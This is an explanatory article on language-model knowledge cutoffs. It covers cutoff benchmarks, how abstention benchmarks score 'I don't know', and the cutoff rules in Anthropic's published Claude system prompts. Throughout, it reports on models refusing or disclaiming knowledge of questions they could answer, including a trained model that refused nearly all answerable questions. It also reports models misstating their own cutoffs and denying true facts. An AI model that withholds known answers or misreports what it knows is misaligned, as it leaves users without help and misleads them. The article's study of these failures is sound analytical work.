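A segment's cost measures how much its scores vary, and β is a penalty for each additional break. Suppose ten questions score 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean. Without a break, the mean is 1 and the cost is 10. With a break in the middle, the scores within each segment are identical, so both costs are 0 and the total is β. The algorithm therefore adds the break if β is less than 10. It can find several breaks for one model, and their number doesn't have to be set in advance.

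An answer of "I don't know" earns no points because it shares nothing with the reference answer. Scores can therefore drop because the model has less information about later events or because it declines to answer more often. To help separate the two, the DeepSeek model also flags refusals and evasive answers, and the researchers report how often these occur in each segment.

### Three models and their refusals

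| | gpt-oss-120b | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | June 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Self-reported cutoff | September 2021 | October or November 2023 | April 2024 |
| Breaks in the scores | September 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Refusals before the first break | 5.9% | 6.5% | 28.7% |
| Refusals between the breaks | – | not given | 46.8% |
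| Refusals after the last break | 32.2% | 77.0% | 95.1% |

The stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's developer page, *gpt oss 120b*, gives the exact date as 1 June 2024, so the July date in *LLMLagBench* is slightly wrong. The model's answer is almost three years too early by OpenAI's date and two years too early by the benchmark's.

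However, gpt-oss-120b didn't behave as if its knowledge ended in September 2021. About three quarters of the questions before the break concerned later events, but it refused only 5.9% of the questions in that period. It also attempted about two thirds of those after the break. Assuming refusals scored zero, its attempted answers averaged 0.77 points before the break and 0.28 after it. Its main problem with newer events was therefore wrong answers rather than false disclaimers. The period after the break includes events from shortly before the stated cutoff as well as long after it, so the average may understate what the model knows about early 2024.

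Grok-4, from xAI, averaged 1.67 points until November 2024 and then refused most questions. The break matches the cutoff xAI states, but the model reported a cutoff about a year earlier, when its scores show no break.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial training phase, after which Anthropic added less data. But if refusals scored zero, the model's attempted answers averaged 1.75 points both before and after February 2023, so the increase in refusals accounts for the whole drop. The model may have declined only questions it couldn't answer, or also some that it could. Requiring it to answer every question would help show whether it declined questions it could have answered.

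Other developers' models also give reason to doubt that the February break reflects how Anthropic trained the model. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta and Amazon, have a first break between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have relied on similar data that became scarcer afterwards.

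None of the three models had a break at its self-reported cutoff, although a sharp rise in refusals there should have produced one. This suggests that a model can misstate its cutoff and still answer some questions about later laws. But the benchmark's prompt doesn't mention a cutoff. If a user asks the model for its cutoff and then asks about a law, the wrong date is already in the conversation and may affect the answer.

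### GPT-4o and the Biden–Xi meeting

GPT-4o's stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs all fall in October 2023. But in *LLMLagBench* the model refused 99% of the questions after the measured cutoff, so that date shows where it stopped answering, which may not be where its knowledge ended.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example of knowledge that such refusals might hide. The researchers asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then added a sentence to the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) to tell the model that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023. This time it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was officially announced on 8 November, after the model's stated cutoff.

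The first reply is closer to a false denial than to a false disclaimer, because it states that no record exists and doesn't mention a cutoff. But the researchers can't confirm that GPT-4o knew about the meeting. The press was already discussing a visit by Xi in October, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. The test also used only one question. A stronger one would use many events from November 2023 with details nobody could have predicted, and events from late 2024 as a control. If the changed date improved answers about November 2023 but not about late 2024, guessing would be a poor explanation.

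If a prompt gives a cutoff date that is too early, it could keep the model from correctly answering a question about a recent law. A date that is too late might bring out the answer, but it might also make the model more likely to invent one.

### Why one model has several effective cutoffs

A model that correctly repeats its developer's cutoff date may still mislead someone who asks about a particular law. Cheng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a person who gets tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023. If most of what the model learned about the tax code dates from 2022, the advice may be out of date. Their tests included Wikipedia pages and newspaper articles.

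The newspaper results matched the end dates of the models' training data much more closely than the Wikipedia results did. Models whose web data ended in 2020 were worse at predicting *New York Times* articles published after early 2020. Publishers rarely rewrite an old article, so extra copies of it contain the same text. A Wikipedia page changes over the years, so models also train on outdated versions of it. Statutes change in the same way, while judgments usually stay as the court issued them. A model might therefore be more up to date on judgments than on the text of a code, though Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

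A training dataset can contain old copies of a website's pages even after the site itself is removed. RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages up to February 2023, excludes Wikipedia's own site but includes copies of its pages from other sites. Models trained on RefinedWeb best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

The clearest evidence that the number of copies matters comes from two versions of Pythia, both trained on the Pile. For one version, the developers removed duplicates from the training data, including extra copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. This moved the model's effective cutoff from around March 2020 to an earlier date, because older copies from web crawls remained. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model less current. A developer who wanted a model to learn the latest version of a legal code could try repeating that version in the training data.

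Researchers can trace such causes only if the training data is public. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) is an article by Ai2, the institute that develops the open OLMo models. In it, Marc Marone, one of Cheng's co-authors, explains that the team also applied its method to some closed models but couldn't verify the results.

### Telling a model what year it is

A model needs an estimate of the current date to judge whether a law is recent. An operator can put the date in the system prompt, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem and co-authors) shows that this may have only a limited effect. The researchers measured the year a model treats as current both by asking it directly and by inferring the year from the verb tense it prefers in phrases about different years.

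The researchers tested a small OLMo 2 model with one billion weights, which they had fine-tuned with the current year in its system prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on example conversations, which makes a model behave like an assistant. They then told the model that it was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. When they asked what year it was, the model gave the year from the prompt in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt for only six of the 351 years (1.7%) and was always between 2019 and 2030.

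The size of the gap depends on the model. A similar OLMo 2 model without a date in its fine-tuning prompts gave the right year in 50.7% of cases, and its tenses matched in 1.4%. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger open model, and Qwen3.5-9B both always gave the year from the prompt, but their tenses matched in 53.3% and 1.1% of cases, respectively.

Suppose a system prompt gives the date as October 2026, and a tenant in Norland asks about the notice period, which an amendment raised from 30 to 60 days in July 2025. The model may correctly give the year as 2026 and still write that the amendment "will take effect" in 2025. If it treats the amendment as a future event, it may give the old period or write that it can't know the new one, even if it had learned the amendment's text before the law came into force.

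This is an extrapolation from verb tenses to legal answers. Van Adrichem and co-authors say that a model with a wrong sense of time might refuse too often, but they didn't measure refusals.

### What causes a wrong self-report

There is direct evidence that system prompts and fine-tuning can change the date a model gives, although the fine-tuning experiments concern the current year, not the cutoff. Two other explanations, a shortage of text about recent months and imitation of older chatbots, are still conjectures.

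When the system prompt gave GPT-4o a cutoff of November 2023, the model repeated that date in its answer. Developers use this effect too. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster writing for the company confirms that it added a sentence stating the cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message because the model made more mistakes about events from the previous year without it.

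The message format for gpt-oss also has a place for the cutoff date, and OpenAI warns developers that the models won't work correctly without this format. The example message in OpenAI's model card includes the correct date, June 2024. A model with that date in its prompt would be unlikely to answer "September 2021", so the prompt in the *LLMLagBench* test may not have included it. The paper doesn't specify the system prompt it used for this question.

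A wrong date could also come from a system prompt. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reports that GPT-5.4 gave a cutoff of June 2024, attributed it to its system prompt, and declined to state later facts reliably. OpenAI's documentation lists the cutoff as August 2025. Another user in the thread got news up to June 2025 from the model without search. If both accounts are right, some of the model's disclaimers were false. One person who replied reproduced the wrong date and suspected the platform's system prompt, but the thread doesn't establish the cause.

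In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a forum thread from May 2026, users reported that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, although the documentation gives 1 December 2025. In one interface, the model reported August 2025 instead. When a user asked for the latest news on the war in Ukraine without search, the model's account stopped in June 2024. A reply that seems to come from OpenAI staff says that the model may be repeating an outdated date, the request may have gone to a different model, or the documentation or interface may be wrong. These reports are uncontrolled, and a model may describe its own system prompt incorrectly. Still, the example message for gpt-oss also gives June 2024, so OpenAI may have reused an old template.

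*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports controlled experiments on how fine-tuning affects the year a model gives as the current one. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016 and varied with the wording of the prompt. After fine-tuning, they consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model again with every year in the data shifted by a fixed number. With a shift of 200 years, it gave 2223. When they instead removed all examples containing years, it gave 2021. Fine-tuning could plausibly set a self-reported cutoff in the same way, but the experiments didn't test this.

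A shortage of recent text could contribute. People write about an event for years, so when a developer collects training data, the latest months have had the least time to accumulate coverage. The old copies that Cheng and colleagues found would add to the imbalance, but the researchers didn't ask models for their cutoffs. The verb-tense results suggest that the shortage isn't the full explanation. In 13 base models, the year implied by the tenses was on average only ten months from the end of the training data. The weights can therefore contain a fairly good indication of when the data ends, even if a model states a much earlier date.

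The main evidence for imitation is that several models give September 2021 as their cutoff, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In *LLMLagBench*, both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 reported that month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two dates. These models may have learned the date from ChatGPT conversations posted online, or from fine-tuning examples written by an older chatbot. But OpenAI developed both GPT-3.5 and the gpt-oss models, so the gpt-oss models could also have learned it from OpenAI's own fine-tuning data.

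Researchers could test this by fine-tuning three copies of one open model on the same conversations, changing only the replies about the assistant's cutoff. They would give September 2021 as the cutoff in the first copy's training data, use a different date in the second's, and leave those replies out of the third's. If the first two copies then gave the dates they were trained on, that would show that imitation is a cause. Asking all three about laws passed after September 2021 would show whether learning a wrong cutoff also makes a model claim not to know things it does know.

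## How benchmarks score an admission of ignorance

A benchmark that gives credit whenever a model says it doesn't know will also give credit when the model does know the answer, while giving credit only for correct answers encourages guessing. Developers use benchmark scores to compare versions of a model, so the scoring can affect how a model answers questions about new laws.

### Deciding which questions a model should decline

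Before benchmark designers can score an "I don't know", they must decide whether it was the right reply. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should decline, for example because they lack necessary details or rest on a false assumption. For questions whose answers change over time, they compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 copies of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions. They labelled a question as one that every model should decline if its answer differed between the two copies.

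These labels use the same dates for all 20 models in the study, regardless of what each one knows. Suppose a country replaced its prime minister in June 2024. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so it has good reason to say it doesn't know who the current prime minister is. But both copies of FreshQA give the same name, so the labels count this disclaimer as a mistake. A model trained in 2026 has probably learned what changed in November 2024, but it would lose credit for stating it without a disclaimer unless someone updated the labels.

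*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* presents EHQ-3000, which has 750 questions in each of four categories: events after a model's cutoff, invented people and things, obscure but true facts, and documents with the answer removed. The researchers check the date of each event against each model's cutoff. Every event came after the cutoffs of all 14 models in the main analysis, so they all got the same questions. The models still answered 4.8% of the post-cutoff questions, roughly 500 answers, correctly and without qualification. These could be lucky guesses, or the models' training data could include some events from after their stated cutoffs.

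*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the video game Minecraft, which regularly gets new items. It has 700 questions answerable from the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025 and 300 about facts from pages created later. In the tests with retrieval, models could search only the older pages. To check whether a model had already learned the newer facts, the researchers compared published cutoffs and graded the model's answers to the 300 questions without retrieval. The other two benchmarks have no such check. However, the check would miss a model that had learned the facts but declined to give them, unless the models were required to answer.

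### The same reply under three schemes

In AbstentionBench, a language model judges whether each reply is an abstention. For questions whose answers change over time, the judge is instructed to accept either a statement that the tested model lacks current information or an approximate answer with a warning about its training cutoff. An answer without a warning doesn't count as an abstention, even if it is correct. This is defensible because a law may have changed since training and a warning is rarely out of place. However, a correct answer with a warning scores no higher than a refusal to answer.

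EHQ-3000 sorts replies into abstentions, qualified answers, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong answers. Of the total score, 30% depends on the share of replies that are abstentions or qualified answers, and 45% on avoiding unqualified wrong answers. The remaining 25% depends on how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives an unqualified answer. Excluding that 25%, an abstention or a qualified answer earns 0.75 points, an unqualified correct answer 0.45, and an unqualified wrong answer nothing.

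DeclineCraft separates admitting ignorance from denying that something exists. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the wiki has documented the item only since July 2025. Given older pages, Gemma 4 31B replied that it would need to know whether the armor exists. Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues note that if a model denies that a newly passed law exists, the person who asked may know that it does, but an AI agent that relies on the reply may not notice that the denial is unfounded.

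Suppose a benchmark includes Norland's change from 30 to 60 days' notice as an event after the model's cutoff, but the model has learned about it. The table applies each scheme's published rules to five possible replies.

| Reply | AbstentionBench | EHQ-3000, without the confidence part | DeclineCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sixty days." | Fail | 0.45 | Fail |
| "That may be after my cutoff, so I don't know." | Pass | 0.75 | Pass |
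| "Thirty days, but this may have changed since my cutoff." | Pass | 0.75 | Fail |
| "Thirty days." | Fail | 0 | Fail |
| "No such amendment exists." | May pass | 0 if classed as an answer | Fail |

The second reply, a false disclaimer, scores better than the correct answer under all three schemes. The false denial may pass in AbstentionBench because the judge is also instructed to accept replies that point out a mistaken assumption in the question.

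This problem probably had little effect on the published AbstentionBench results, since most of the models can't have learned what changed in late 2024. It matters more for EHQ-3000's obscure facts, which the models answered correctly and without qualification 23.6% of the time. Before the confidence part of the score is counted, a refusal would have earned 0.30 points more than each of those correct answers. A tenancy rule from a small country is more like these obscure facts than a major news event.

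EHQ-3000 gives no total score to a model that declines every question, because the confidence part is undefined. But a model could decline 2,999 questions, answer one correctly with full confidence, and score almost exactly 1. Actual scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or qualified its answer more often than Claude 5 Sonnet (86% against 74%), but came second because its stated confidence predicted its accuracy less well. When the researchers put the missing answers back into the documents, nearly all models could find them, so the models weren't refusing every question about a document. This check doesn't show whether they withhold facts they remember.

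In Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, declined 71% of the questions it should have, averaged over the datasets. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often than the versions without it. On FreshQA, more accurate models tended to be worse at declining. The scores can't show whether those models guessed more or knew some of the newer answers, though the dates make guessing more likely.

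Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with reasoning both on and off. Giving a model the older wiki pages significantly increased correct abstentions in 38 of the 40 configurations. Letting it request further searches then reduced them in 30. Without retrieval, switching on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstentions in 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average, and most of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed. The findings on reasoning changed when the researchers counted these denials as abstentions, so a benchmark without a separate category for them could miss the change.

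### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many well-known benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit. OpenAI's article about the paper uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know.

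Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and the following scores:

- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and decline when it is below.

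Suppose a tenant asks whether an amendment is in force, and the model is 60% sure that it is. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Answering scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline and score 0. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer scores +0.6 on average, so the model should answer.

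The threshold rule also discourages false disclaimers. A model that is 95% sure of the new notice period would score 0.8 on average by answering, which it would lose by declining. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which varies with the user and the subject, so Kalai and colleagues don't look for an ideal value. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows a fair comparison if the model is told what it is.

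The proof concerns which reply scores best, not what models learn in training. If right-or-wrong scoring were the only influence on training, we would expect models to rarely claim ignorance of something they know. GPT-5 often wrongly claims not to know financial facts, which suggests that something else in its training encouraged this.

### Training that makes models withhold answers

Training a model to recognise what it doesn't know can make it refuse nearly everything. *Know More, Know Clearer* compares several training methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One method, Know What, fine-tunes a model on labels that record whether its answers were correct. The researchers then gave the model a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and encouraged it to reply "the answer is unknown" when it didn't know.

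After Know What training, the model correctly refused 98.16% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused 97.95% of the answerable ones. Its refusals therefore gave almost no indication of which questions it could answer. On a benchmark with only unanswerable questions, the 98.16% would look like an excellent result.

The training doesn't seem to have erased what the model knew. Its average accuracy on eleven other sets of questions was 29.2% before the training and 28.9% after. The researchers don't report making the model answer the questions it refused, so we can't count how often it wrongly claimed not to know. Still, it correctly answered 55% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, so it would be surprising if it knew the answers to only 2% of the answerable questions here.

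The researchers' method did much better. The model attempted 63.37% of the answerable questions, and its correct refusals rose by 12.21% compared with the original model. Training can therefore improve refusals without making a model refuse everything. The size of the difference is less certain, because the researchers set up the competing methods themselves.

One proposed explanation for excessive refusals involves GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Suppose a model only weakly remembers Norland's 60-day rule and gets it right in one attempt out of 20. In a group of eight attempts, all eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. No answer is then better than the others, so the reward doesn't move the model towards the correct one. But GRPO also includes a penalty for moving too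 far from an earlier version of the model. If that version tended to refuse, the penalty pulls the model back towards refusing.

This could explain why a habit of refusing persists. It explains less convincingly why the habit grows, because the penalty pulls a model towards its earlier version, not past it. It also doesn't explain the Know What result, since that method uses supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO. That result may have a simpler explanation. Before Know What training, the model got only 23 to 37% right on the three datasets that supplied the training questions, so most of the labels were probably "incorrect". A model can fit such labels fairly well by always predicting that its answer is wrong.

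Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a copy after each stage of further training. This training made the models better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question. Among questions whose answers change over time, however, more of the models' abstentions were on ones labelled answerable. The training data included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset about when to decline requests, some of which concern recent events. These examples may have taught the models to disclaim knowledge too readily. But the labels come partly from the FreshQA comparison, so some of the disclaimers may have been justified for a model whose data ends in 2023.

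The last stage of Tülu 3's training rewarded correct answers to maths problems and other tasks that software can check. It made the models abstain less, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument. Developers may therefore train the same model in one way that encourages refusals and another that encourages guessing, and the combined effect could differ between subjects.

### Scoring that penalises both errors

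A fair test of legal knowledge should penalise both invented answers and false claims of ignorance. Suppose three models have each learned the new rule for 60 out of 100 amendments and would get the other 40 wrong if they answered. Model A answers the 60 it has learned and declines the rest, model B declines everything, and model C answers everything. The table shows their total points under four scoring rules.

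| Model | Right-or-wrong grading | One point per disclaimer | EHQ-3000 weights, without the confidence part | Threshold rule, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers what it knows | 60 | 40 | 57 | 60 |
| B: declines everything | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| C: answers everything | 60 | 0 | 27 | −60 |

Only the threshold rule ranks A above both B and C. Right-or-wrong grading gives A and C the same score, and the two schemes that reward disclaimers rank B first.

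The threshold rule still can't distinguish B from a model that had learned none of the amendments and declined everything, since both would score 0. To tell them apart, the test must also force the models to answer each question repeatedly, as in the proposed legal version of FinDendro. If B answers 60 questions correctly in at least nine out of ten attempts each, 60 of its 100 disclaimers were false. The results should list this number and the number of false denials separately from the threshold score. A correct answer with a warning about the cutoff should earn the full point, since the warning is useful and the tenant still learns the notice period.

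With ten attempts in which the model must answer and three in which it may decline, each question needs 13 answers instead of one. A test of 300 amendments would need 3,900 answers per model, or 5,700 with three thresholds. Generating short answers takes little compute, so most of the work would be in preparing the questions. In the German study of amended statutes, the legal reviewers rejected more than half of the generated questions. A legal test would also need new amendments for each generation of models, because a law passed after one model's cutoff may be in the next model's training data.

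When a model replies in its own words, a judge has to classify the reply, which adds another source of error. The AbstentionBench judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and the DeclineCraft judge matched the majority of human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70 replies. If a judge misclassifies 12% of replies, it can't reliably measure a false-disclaimer rate of 5%. A fixed "I don't know" option removes the need for a judge, but it can't measure spontaneous disclaimers.

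## What Claude's system prompts say about events after the cutoff

Besides training a model, a developer can influence what it says about recent events by writing instructions into the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, with the date of each revision. According to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), it was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its chat products in April 2026. The prompts are good evidence of how Anthropic wants its models to behave, but they can't show how often the models comply.

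### The rules on later events

The November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2025. It gives Claude these instructions:

- Answer as a highly informed person in May 2025 would when talking to someone on today's date, which the app fills in.
- If the person mentions news from after the cutoff, explain that Claude often can't know about it.
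- For current facts, such as who holds an office, give the latest information from before the cutoff, add that it may have changed, and mention web search.
- Neither agree with nor deny claims about later events, because Claude can't check them with search off.
- Mention the cutoff only when it is relevant.

Norland's parliament adopted the 60-day notice period in March 2025, so a well-informed person in May would have known it was coming. If Opus 4.5 has learned about the amendment and a tenant asks about a notice given in September, it should answer 60 days and warn that the law may have changed since May. Answering only "that may be after my cutoff, so I don't know" would break the rules.

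If parliament had instead adopted the amendment in June, the rules would call for Claude to answer 30 days, with the same warning. That answer would be out of date, but the tenant would know to check it. If the tenant had also heard about a change to 60 days, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it, but could say that the period is 60 days if the reported amendment is in force.

Anthropic made the wording stricter in February 2026. The prompt for Opus 4.6 requires Claude to say when it isn't "absolutely certain" that something it remembers is true and relevant, and to add a warning whenever later developments could have superseded its knowledge. Parliaments can amend almost any statute, so if Claude followed this literally, it would add a warning to nearly every legal answer.

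The July 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a shorter version of these rules without the word "absolutely". Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French documentation page, reproduces the prompt in English. The prompt also tells Claude to keep warnings brief and spend most of a reply on the main answer. The revision of 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has the same cutoff rules.

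The September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, adds two rules (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). If Claude gives a figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it must say so. If it has "no real basis" for one, it must say that it doesn't know instead of guessing. The rules separate what Claude can't check from what it doesn't know, so a model that remembers the 60-day period but has no search tool should give the number and mention that it hasn't checked it.

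To follow these rules, a model has to tell remembering from guessing. GPT-5 often failed to do this with financial facts, and if Claude can't do it either, an instruction won't give it the ability.

### When Claude should search

In the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to use an available tool, including search, to find missing information before asking the user for it: "Acting with tools is preferred over asking the person to do the lookup themselves." Under this rule, a model with search should look up Norland's notice period instead of sending the tenant to a website.

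The November prompt for Opus 5 has no such general rule. Its cutoff section only has Claude suggest that the user turn search on. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the newer index page, explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. This is probably the reason for the difference, and chats with search on may follow different instructions. The published prompts also leave out the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does, and Willison considers these arguably more important for anyone who wants to get the most out of the app.

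By 30 October 2026, Anthropic had added a section to the Opus 5 prompt that does set a strict search rule for one subject, over-the-counter medicines for children. If Claude can search, it must find the product's label and compare it with an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory, and should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Claude can follow this rule without claiming ignorance by truthfully saying that it won't give a dose from memory.

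The prompt has no equivalent rule for law. On legal questions, Claude should give people the facts they need to decide for themselves, avoid confident recommendations and mention that it isn't a lawyer. A ban on quoting legal deadlines from memory would prevent outdated answers, but it would also stop the model from giving the deadlines it remembers correctly. Such a ban makes more sense for medicines, because a small error can harm an infant and the correct dose is often printed on the package, whereas a tenant may not know which act to look up.

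### Reliable knowledge and the end of training data

The cutoff in the prompt can differ from the date the training data ends. The table compares the reliable cutoff in each prompt with that date. For the first four models, the training data date comes from Anthropic's help page. The last column shows whether the prompt states who the American president is.

| Model and date of prompt | Reliable cutoff | End of training data | Names the president |
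|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 and January 2026 | End of May 2025 | August 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | End of May 2025 | August 2025 | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | August 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | End of January 2026 | January 2026 | No |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | End of May 2026 | Early June 2026 at the latest | No |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | End of June 2026 | Not listed | No |

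The training data for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 continues for up to three months after their reliable cutoff, which Anthropic's prompts define as the date after which Claude can't answer questions reliably. A shortage of text about the latest months plausibly explains the gap. The gap may be longer for Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a later end date for its training data than the help page does. The two dates fall in the same month for Opus 4.7 and, according to the post *Claude Opus 4.8*, for its successor.

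Opus 5's training data must end by early June, because its prompt describes events from 9 June onwards as later than its training data.

The instructions are most likely to cause false disclaimers about events between the two dates. Suppose a country adopted a new tax rate in July 2025 and Opus 4.6 learned it. The prompt tells the model that it can't answer reliably about July and should neither confirm nor deny what a user reports. A model that follows this instruction may withhold a rate it could have given correctly. The instruction can still be sensible, since the model will probably be wrong about many other events from that month, but it applies the same caution to every subject. In some areas of law, the model may also be unreliable about events well before May, for which the prompt gives no special reason for caution.

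When Anthropic published the first prompts for its newer models, the period without reliable knowledge had shortened from almost six months for Opus 4.5 to less than two months for Opus 5. But older models remain in use, and the period lengthens as they age. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) still gave January 2026 as that model's cutoff, more than nine months earlier.

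A conversation can also contain more than one correct cutoff date, because users can switch models partway through. In the prompt for Opus 4.8, Anthropic tells Claude that earlier messages that give a different cutoff may be accurate. This should keep the new model from treating the earlier model's date as a mistake, though the different dates could still confuse the user.

### The line about the president

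The Opus 4.6 prompt has a short section on the US presidential election of November 2024. It states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris, took office on 20 January 2025 and is the current president. It instructs Claude to mention this only when relevant.

Willison explains that without the section, the model would deny that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's cutoff date combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. His post doesn't include an example of the denial, and the prompt doesn't include a reason for the section.

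Trump's inauguration came four months before Opus 4.6's reliable cutoff. If the model denied that he was president, the rule against denying later events wouldn't have helped, because it covers only events after the cutoff. The denial would also have come from something true the model had learned about 2020, which made a true statement about 2025 look false, rather than from a simple lack of data.

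The same could happen with a law. Suppose Norland's parliament rejected a 60-day notice period in 2021, and newspapers corrected a widespread rumour that it had passed. A model trained on those corrections might tell a tenant in September 2025 that the 60-day rule is a false rumour.

The line about the president is missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt, which Willison attributes to the new cutoff of January 2026. The table shows that the new cutoff can't be the full explanation. Sonnet 4.6's prompt also lacked the line, though its reliable cutoff was August 2025. Anthropic also left the line out of both Opus 4.5 prompts, even though that model had the same two dates as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have made the mistake more often than Opus 4.5, or Anthropic may have noticed it only later. In either case, we can't tell from a model's cutoff date which facts it will deny.

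Anthropic also corrects an older fact in its prompts. It tells Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because another organisation, NEDA, has permanently disconnected its own. Many web pages probably still recommend the old helpline, just as many copies of a repealed statute remain online. The correction was still in the Opus 5 prompt in November 2026. Newer training data may not have been enough to displace the old recommendation, or Anthropic may have kept the line as a precaution.

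### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice about a recent regulatory act. Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it suspended access to both models to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* also includes an apology for the outage among its announcements.

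In the notice, Anthropic tells Claude that these events came after its training data and that it knows about them only from the notice. If a user asks, Claude should confirm the events and not deny that the suspension happened. It should give a fair account without personal opinions and refer the user to Anthropic's public statement for more. Because the situation may have changed, Claude should search for newer information if it can, and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website.

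The notice overrides the general rule, under which Claude would neither confirm nor deny the suspension. That would be an odd answer from Anthropic's own product about Anthropic's models. Willison thinks the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which often suggest that somebody once did what the sign forbids. If that applies here, an early version of Opus 5 may have denied the suspension in testing. Anthropic could also have added the notice as a precaution, and the prompt doesn't show which explanation is right.

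The notice gives Opus 5 the date the controls ended, so the model has no reason to describe them as still in force. But the notice doesn't identify the regulation, describe its terms or explain whom it covered. Claude can use it to answer whether Anthropic suspended access, but not what the order prohibited, which is what a lawyer would probably ask.

Other models' prompts don't include the notice. Opus 4.7's knowledge ends in January 2026, well before the suspension, but its Anthropic prompts of 30 October and 9 November contain only the general rule, even though they describe the newest Fable and Mythos models. With search off, Opus 4.7 should therefore respond to a question about the controls with a disclaimer, whereas Opus 5 should confirm them.

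Fable 5.1's prompt has no notice either, and the model's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. The suspension falls in the last three weeks of that period, and Anthropic restored access one day after the period ended. A model with patchy knowledge of those weeks might have learned about the suspension but not its end, and describe access as still blocked. The prompt makes this less likely because it describes Fable 5.1 itself as generally available.

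### Could notices cover new laws?

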